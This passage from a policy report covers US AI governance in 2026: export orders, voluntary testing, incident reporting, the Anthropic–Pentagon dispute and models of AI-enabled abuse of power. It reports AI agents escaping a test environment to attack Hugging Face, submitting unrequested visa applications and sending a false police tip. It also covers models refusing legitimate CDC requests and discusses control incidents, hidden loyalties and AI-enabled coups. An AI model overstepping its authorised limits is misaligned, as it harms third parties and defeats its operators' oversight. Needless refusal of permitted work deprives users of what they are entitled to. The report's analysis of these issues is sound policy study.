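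Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, took questions about the order from the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked him about a news report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI.

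One part of the department assessed the models and another supplied the legal power. That division of labour is sensible if the assessment is sound, but it is hard to know whether this one was. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly made the order necessary. CAISI may still have considered the remaining risk too high, but it has published nothing that would show whether it did.

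Kessler also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said that "is informed" letters don't need their approval. An application to ship a single machine abroad can therefore get more scrutiny than an order that takes a model offline worldwide. His answer explains the bureau's usual practice with such letters but does not resolve the members' question about the emerging-technology provision, on which Lutnick had also relied.

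Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary process in the president's order of 2 June. That order ruled out compulsory licensing, but Kessler was in effect telling developers that they might need a licence anyway if they didn't volunteer.

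### Legion's lawsuit

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, employs Canadian programmers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It argued that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival in a market where competitors always use the newest models. It also claimed that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export statute and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

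The court never decided these claims, so the outcome is neither a victory nor a defeat for the government. Legion voluntarily dropped the case in early July, days after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). This suggests how an order of this kind can end before a court rules on it. Eighteen days is very little time for a federal court to decide a case, even though it is a long time for a software company to go without a model. Once the order is withdrawn, a customer that only wanted its model back has little reason to keep paying lawyers.

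Anthropic had a much larger stake but did not file its own suit against the order. It had confidentially filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and investors dislike an open-ended fight with a regulator. It was also already in court with the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a security risk. When Legion sued, Anthropic responded by thanking the administration for working quickly towards a solution.

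According to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report on 31 July gave Congress three broad options: more oversight, new legislation, or waiting for the courts. For export controls, waiting for the courts now means waiting until an official sends another letter and someone litigates it to a judgment.

### What one case can show

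The June order showed that an American official can stop a frontier model already in use within hours, without asking a judge or Congress and without a formal review by other departments. Legal texts leave open whether this can happen in practice. Anthropic thought the order unjustified but obeyed it for fear of penalties, before anyone had tested whether it was lawful.

As of December 2026, it is still unknown whether the order was lawful. A company's compliance is poor evidence about the law, especially when disobeying could bring criminal charges. The order's withdrawal doesn't answer the question either, because Lutnick did not give up the legal claim behind it.

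The case also reveals little about how far the power extends. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. A developer that can verify nationality could respond to the next letter by cutting off only foreign users, and the government would again have no clear way to stop a purely domestic release. The order worked on closed models run by a company based in the United States, and would have come too late for a model with open weights. Because Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration, outsiders can't tell how much of the order was a response to the models and how much to the company. "Is informed" letters are normally private, so the public record might not show whether another developer has received one.

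No change of government has yet tested the power. The same commerce secretary imposed and lifted the controls, under the same president. His successors will have the statute, the regulations and the example, and they could send a similar letter on their first day or leave the power unused for years. A new president's stated views may not help much to predict which. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the order departed sharply from the Trump administration's earlier "hands off" approach to exports of AI models. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, a later secretary would have much firmer authority over remote access than Lutnick had. If a court instead held that remote use is not an export, a later secretary would need Congress to change the law before repeating the June order.

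## Voluntary testing and official responses to the AI incidents of 2026

Ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that depended on developers' consent. His administration mostly kept to that approach for the rest of the year, even after AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) entered other organisations' systems without permission.

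### The order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) creates a category called the "covered frontier model". It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) 60 days to build classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting officials such as the head of CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted.

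A developer first asks whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The order does not require a developer to come forward, wait for the results or change anything if the tests go badly. Of the seven powers over AI, the order gives officials only the power to test, and only with the developer's consent.

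The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one significant. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model counts, and foreign developers may not want to hand a model to an American spy agency. One justification for secrecy is that published tests would show attackers which weaknesses worry officials most. But secrecy also means a later NSA director could raise the threshold until almost no models counted, and the public might never find out.

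Some officials had wanted more. Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, floated the idea of licensing AI models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The technology industry and other White House officials objected. By May the draft order ruled out an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes, but it allowed 90 days for review.

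Trump refused to sign that version on 21 May, when executives had already gathered for the ceremony. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of" America's lead over China. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, attribute the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 to worries about opening the door to regulation. Little else seems to have changed, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to a leaked draft. One president's objection removed two-thirds of the review period before the policy began, and a successor could remove the rest just as easily.

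The order's licensing clause reads, "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot use that section to require a licence, but the clause does not stop them from requiring one under another law. A later section preserves all of agencies' existing legal authority, and another denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. When Lutnick demanded that Anthropic obtain an export licence, the company could complain that he had contradicted the spirit of the order, but it could not sue him for breaching it.

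### Gold Eagle and the private rulebook

In July the White House announced "Gold Eagle", a group in which AI developers, government departments and essential service providers share information about software flaws that advanced models find. Verdict reports that it also organises joint responses. It appears to be the clearinghouse that the June order directed the Treasury to form "in voluntary collaboration" with industry. Gold Eagle can help a hospital or bank learn about a flaw sooner, but it cannot order a company to repair its software. CISA can issue binding security directives, but only to civilian federal agencies.

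Companies' willingness to take part depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some sharing and monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance law. The act is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If Congress lets it lapse, cooperating will carry more legal risk for companies, even if the White House changes nothing.

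The departments' deadline for the testing framework was 1 August. Three days later, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the rules private, which made smaller developers unhappy. Developers who were not at the meeting can hardly follow rules they have not seen, and Congress will find it hard to judge whether a later administration has kept to them.

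### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking systems in unintended ways, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

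Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor or common test method, so each company can choose its own examiner. The companies will also meet regularly to write the standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty. The signatories accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

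Existing law could make the promises partly enforceable. If a company advertised independent audits and never commissioned any, the FTC might treat that as a deceptive practice, and some state attorneys general could probably bring similar claims. But a president can now dismiss commissioners who pursue a case he dislikes. Illinois's audit law is more durable, because neither a new president nor a company's new chief executive can abandon it unilaterally.

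### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. He called it the Super Intelligence Force. Five days earlier, he had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

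Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's three vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice taking part from outside government. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to horizonlaunchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Vance and Bessent had questioned AI executives about model security in April, but the June order gave Vance's office no formal task.

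The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harms of too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The force cannot itself fine a developer, block a model or compel testimony. Some of its members have such powers through their own agencies, so it may matter most as a place where they agree on which existing powers to use. Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A new president could dissolve the force immediately or ignore its report.

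The task force's limits became clear within a week. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The next day the task force announced that developers must disclose and remedy such incidents, calling this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Whether the law should require such reports is reportedly one of the questions the task force's charter lists for study. On 17 October Clayton told an interviewer that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026) describes mandatory reporting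 as something the task force was considering. The announcement was therefore a non-binding request, though it was worded as a requirement.

The force has since moved towards a reporting system. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it asked Michael to design a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The following day the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI, published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Their central distinction, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is between ordinary cyber incidents, in which the computer system is the target, and "control incidents", in which the AI system is the source. In a control incident, the AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed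 and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company, which is broader than most of California's definition. However, the agencies do not treat an attacker tricking the model into misbehaving as the primary cause of a control incident.

The agencies also want to hear about near misses. They advise developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. The advice is sensible, but each developer decides for itself whether it has done enough to restart.

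On 12 November Michael updated the force on national reporting standards, which it had still not finished. A statute might not have produced standards much faster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials had yet to settle which incidents companies must report. Some of the technical work predates the force and could outlast it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) draws on a May meeting of more than 400 people and sets out plans to update the agency's guidance on incident response.

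Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The Justice Department now has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. A developer might reasonably wonder whether an honest report to Clayton's group will reach the task force. The task force has also absorbed the team that challenges state AI laws, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Bracewell's lawyers expect that a new practice of notifying the task force before opening investigations or bringing charges will tend to slow cases.

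### The incidents and who responded

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed further intrusions by their agents, often weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

| Response | Legal basis | Was an answer compulsory? | What it led to, or could lead to |
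|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September | None; company decisions | No known order required a pause | Some work stopped for weeks; the companies set the terms for resuming |
| FTC inquiry, confirmed 30 September | FTC Act | Yes, where the commission issues a formal demand | A settlement or lawsuit could require changes |
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI, September | Congress's power to investigate | Only under a subpoena | Committees change hands in January 2027 |
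| Super Intelligence Force's demand for disclosure, 9 October | None named | No penalty named | Reporting standards unfinished in mid-November |
| European Commission's information requests | AI Act, Article 91 | Yes; a company that refuses or misleads risks a fine | Evidence on compliance; a fine takes further steps |
| Australian parliamentary hearing | Parliament's power to call witnesses | For witnesses in Australia, if summoned | A committee can recommend action but cannot order it |
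| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November | State unfair-competition and public-nuisance law | Yes; OpenAI must respond or risk losing by default | A court order on safe testing, if the state wins |

The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers, so its inquiry has more legal power than anything Clayton's group has done. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it was not purely a response to the attack. Ferguson's position on the force also links the inquiry to the White House, which could help him coordinate with other agencies or make it easier for the president to steer the case.

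Josh Hawley of Missouri, a senator from the president's own party, opened the Senate inquiry, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). Republicans lose their committee chairs in January, so Democrats will decide whether it continues as an official inquiry. They may well want to continue it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

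The European Commission had the clearest power to demand answers about models, but a developer could dispute questions about a model that misbehaved in an American laboratory before it reached the EU market. Australia's parliament could ask about the same events in public, though a summons has little practical effect on an executive in San Francisco.

Federal criminal law might also apply. The June order told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and expressly mentioned AI agents. It is much less clear that prosecutors could charge a developer whose agent acted without instructions, because offences under the main computer-crime statute generally require intentional or knowing access. The law firm Ropes & Gray says liability for agents is getting more attention and notes that the Supreme Court has read the statute narrowly.

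### When a request is hard to refuse

Ropes & Gray argues that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the standard expected of a careful company. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, find no penalty in the June order for companies that stay out, but warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage in government contracts, cybersecurity help and the selection of trusted partners. Cooper and colleagues add that a developer that skips the tests could face criticism if its model later harms national security.

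OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and Kessler's warning to developers who avoid the voluntary process both support this argument as it applies to releases. After what happened to Anthropic, the warning was a credible threat. But no developer is publicly known to have refused the tests and then suffered for it. Companies may also cooperate because they find the NSA's findings useful, and outsiders could not tell that motive from fear of punishment.

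OpenAI and Anthropic did, however, pause some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

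These decisions were costly, so the companies' promises had some substance. But there is no public evidence that an official ordered any of the pauses or had to approve a restart. Developers and officials can respond only to incidents they know about, and the companies missed some of what their models were doing. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September.

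The June events and the later pauses probably differed because the models were at different stages of development. Before a release, officials know roughly when it will happen and can threaten the developer with an export licence requirement or the loss of contracts. Most of the known incidents happened during training and testing, possibly months before the 30-day review would have begun. That review also measures how good a model is at cyberattacks, not whether it will stay inside a test environment. Even if the June process had been compulsory, it might therefore have missed the Hugging Face attack.

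Kupor has said that the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", and MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he wants officials to be able to verify outside audits. OpenAI gives a good reason for this in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, arguing that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. A developer that decides alone when to resume training lacks much of that knowledge.

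Making testing compulsory would not be enough by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISSI under which, as under the American AI Security Act, developers could go ahead with a release if officials missed the deadline. CAISSI could not block a release even if it finished the evaluation in time. Voluntary testing is weaker still under a new president, who could leave the June order in place but let developers know that the administration would not object if they stopped taking part.

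## AI used by governments themselves: who commands it and what a successor inherits

Governments also use AI systems in their own offices and armed forces. In the United States, the White House budget office sets the rules for civilian agencies by memo, and the defense secretary sets them for the military. The next administration inherits the contracts, the software and the routines staff have built around that software.

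### Anthropic's two limits

The main American dispute over such use began with a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, which the Defense Department awarded to Anthropic in July 2025. The department started calling itself the Department of War that September. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users had a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

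In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

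Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, though departments that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Several agencies began cutting off access that day with only a social media post to act on.

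Hegseth signed the formal designation afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that use similar terms for the danger but define it differently. Under 10 USC 3252, which Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military networks, he can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 USC 4713) covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law before a trial judge in California and the designation under the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

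The California judge, Rita Lin, granted a preliminary injunction in March, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. Its judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation breached section 3252 and had no reasoned basis. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who had conducted the negotiations. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government did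 not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The day after the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on the contract, which he would be unlikely to write to a company he suspected of sabotage.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way under the 2018 Act, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that a developer "manipulates" a product when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive. Both decisions could therefore be legally correct.

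The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. Both courts seem to have considered the same two incidents: Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and someone at Anthropic raised a question about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection to the operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, thought the same kind of evidence made it reasonable to fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. He also thought the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for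 its opinions.

A commander has good reason to avoid a model that might refuse at the wrong moment, but the department could have bought a different one, as Lin agreed it was free to do. The designation also kept Claude out of other companies' defence work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress had been worried about foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. That seems the more natural reading of a law about supply-chain security, although Congress chose the broad terms "any person" and "manipulate".

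Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one. No decision was public by early December. Claude remains barred from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation also stands.

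### Who decides the permitted uses

Anthropic controlled little beyond what it sold and how it trained it. It could not see what military users typed or enforce its usage policy by technical means, so the two limits were promises in a contract. A supplier can decline the next contract, but declining has less effect when competitors accept the terms. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the time Anthropic lost its place there.

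The department decided most of what happened. Its own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful under its "any lawful use" clause, so the clause leaves the initial decision with the department. A court may correct them later if someone with standing to sue finds out in time, but often nobody will find out because many military and intelligence uses are secret.

Congress wrote both supply-chain laws, but neither specifies what a military AI system may do. Only a statute on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance would bind every supplier and every later secretary. The courts ruled on whether the government could punish or exclude Anthropic, but they did not decide whether Claude should control a weapon.

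A later defense secretary can rewrite the January memo and withdraw the designation without asking Congress, but contracts signed before then will still carry the clause. A new administration that wants limits can impose them on its own staff by policy. If it wants to use AI more aggressively, it will inherit models with no contractual restrictions to renegotiate. If Anthropic's two limits had stayed in the contract, a new president would have needed the company's agreement to remove them, or would have had to wait for the contract to end.

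### Peterson's model: how a successor learns the rules

Civilian agencies more often restrain their use of AI through procedures (written criteria, records and review) than through contract limits. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a mathematical model to argue that such procedures can also help a later government abuse the system.

The model has three stages. First, legislators and officials set up safeguards, which change slowly. Then institutions under pressure to save money or time choose how much AI to use. Finally, a new executive takes over what they built. With probability δ, that executive is an autocrat who wants to weaken the checks on his power.

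In the second stage, institutions choose the scale and codification of AI-assisted review. Scale, x, is the share of official activity that goes through this review. Codification, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how standardised and repeatable the review is. An AI system gives uncertain answers, and an agency has a limited number of people to check the doubtful cases. If the agency sends many more cases through the system, it must turn more of those uncertain answers into fixed rules, or its reviewers will have more cases than they can handle.

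The review then either passes or flags each proposed action. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". The law does not settle every case, so some actions that pass are lawful on their face but still harmful to democracy.

An executive who wants a traditional regulatory agency to harass his opponents has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and any of them may refuse or leak. If the agency uses AI review instead, his staff can draft an order, see why the system flags it, and reword it until it passes. Because the criteria are stable, what they learn in one office also works in the next.

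Peterson treats this as a search. The chance of success depends on the number of decision points, the number of attempts at each, and the chance that any one attempt passes, does real damage and lasts long enough to matter. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing all three, 50 attempts at each of 20 decision points give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a safeguard cuts the attempts to 10 at each point, that chance drops to 18%.

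His main results use a simpler formula. The chance of abuse within the letter of the law is 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs. Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without AI, and η is how much scale and codification together add to it. Safeguards lower both. Open lawbreaking has its own chance of success, F₀, which falls as codification rises because records make violations easier to catch. Democracy fails if either route works, so the total risk under an autocrat is 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

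The two routes have opposing effects. In an illustration with invented numbers, 80% of decisions go through the system, with μ₀ = 0.1, η = 1 and F₀ = 0.6(1 − s)².

| Codification (s) | Open lawbreaking succeeds | Abuse within the letter of the law succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.45 | 18% | 37% | 48% |
| 1 | 0% | 59% | 59% |

In Peterson's model, the first half of the codification makes the country safer because clear records stop blatant violations. After that, few blatant violations remain, and each further rule mostly helps insiders learn what will be approved. Reforms usually make decisions easier for outsiders to audit and also make the approval criteria more uniform for insiders. In the model, the first change always lowers the risk and the second always raises it.

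His last result is that the risk from AI adopted during a budget crisis can outlast the crisis. An agency short of money may expand its use of AI without strengthening the safeguards. When the crisis ends, a democratic government may want to reduce the danger, but by then services depend on the system, and the larger it has grown, the more it costs to rebuild. The government therefore repairs only part of it, stopping when further repair no longer seems worth the money. That can leave more risk than anyone would have accepted when designing the system from scratch.

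Peterson suggests limiting how many drafts political appointees can run through review, keeping the people who evaluate actions separate from those who carry them out, and giving courts or other bodies the means to reverse harmful actions quickly. None of these measures requires agencies to keep fewer records.

The model contains no field data, and nobody appears to have tested its predictions. For example, it predicts that after a change of government, actions that pass procedural checks but provoke public dispute should be more common where AI review is broad and standardised. The central claim, that codification helps insiders, is an assumption, and the mathematics derives its consequences, such as the turning point in the table.

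Peterson also assumes that the institutions adopting AI act in good faith and take the risk of a bad successor into account, which probably makes his results too optimistic. On the other hand, clearer rules might shrink the grey area itself, and he concedes that the turning point disappears if they shrink it fast enough. A security agency that must judge who is a "threat" leaves an autocrat much more to exploit than a tax agency with precise rules on whom to audit, which may leave him very little.

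### Officials who can refuse

Subordinates who refuse orders, leak or quarrel are a check on abuse that the equations leave out and Peterson discusses separately. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the legislature. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours.

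*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, centres on this kind of check. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers to take buildings and officials to run ministries, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do that work, far fewer people would be needed. The danger could come from a head of government, a general or the head of an AI company.

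"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which AI could raise the risk of a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law or the institution. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that testing fails to detect and that shows only later. Or a small group could have sole access to a system much better than any other at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. An incoming president could exploit the first without any plot by the previous one, by inheriting AI systems whose designers had trained them to obey whoever holds the office.

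Developers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts, test for hidden loyalties, and secure their systems against tampering. Governments should require these precautions, forbid officials to use state AI for partisan ends, and buy military AI from several suppliers. No single person should command enough military AI to carry out a coup. Legislatures and courts would need capable AI of their own to keep up with the executive.

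The paper argues that a coup does not require a fully automated army, since small forces have carried out coups before. Such a use of AI may still be a long way off, because armies depend on people and office software cannot physically seize a parliament. But contracts and procurement rules made now will shape what later systems accept.

People can also overrate human refusal as a check on unlawful orders. Agencies began to comply within hours of Trump posting his directive about Anthropic, and six months later a judge found the measures unlawful. The threat of dismissal gives officials a strong incentive to obey. An AI system that reliably declined unlawful orders might be a better check than a frightened official, so the effect of using AI depends on how people build it. Officials can also misuse refusal by blocking lawful policies they dislike, which overrides the voters.

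The hardest problem is that the head of government controls most of the buying, and these remedies are partly meant to restrain the head of government. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that trains political safeguards into its models also risks exclusion if the department finds that they interfere with its work. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports Anthropic's argument that American firms now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Each exclusion also leaves the government with one fewer supplier, although the coup report recommends having several.

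### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes a narrower safeguard. Developers would design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the user orders it. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will commit crimes for them. Threats of prison can't deter software as they deter human henchmen, so the paper proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. The strictest requirements would apply to agents that exercise government power.

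The proposal for law-following AI agents avoids part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that might be legal, but a law-following agent would refuse only unlawful orders. A department that asks only for "all lawful uses" has no obvious reason to object to that.

The protection offered by an AI agent that follows the law would depend in practice on who decides what is lawful. An agent on a battlefield cannot wait for a court, and lawyers disagree about many military and surveillance questions. If the agent accepts whatever the administration's lawyers say, it offers little protection against an administration with compliant lawyers. If it relies on its own reading of the law, a developer in San Francisco has in effect trained a legal adviser that can veto the armed forces' decisions. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" might also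 cover that training, because it depends on what the developer did to the product's function, regardless of the developer's reasons.

A workable law-following agent would probably refuse only plainly illegal orders, much as military law expects soldiers to do. It could refuse to fire on a sitting legislature, for example, and send doubtful orders to a human lawyer. This would stop a crude coup more reliably than the gradual abuse in Peterson's model, where the agent would carry out each step because it looks lawful.

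How long the safeguard lasted would depend on its source. If it came from the supplier's training, it would last until the department replaced the model, which a new secretary could order in the first week. If Congress required law-following agents by statute, the secretary would need a new law to remove the requirement, but could still choose who tests whether the agents meet it.

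## American AI policy before and after changes of president and Congress

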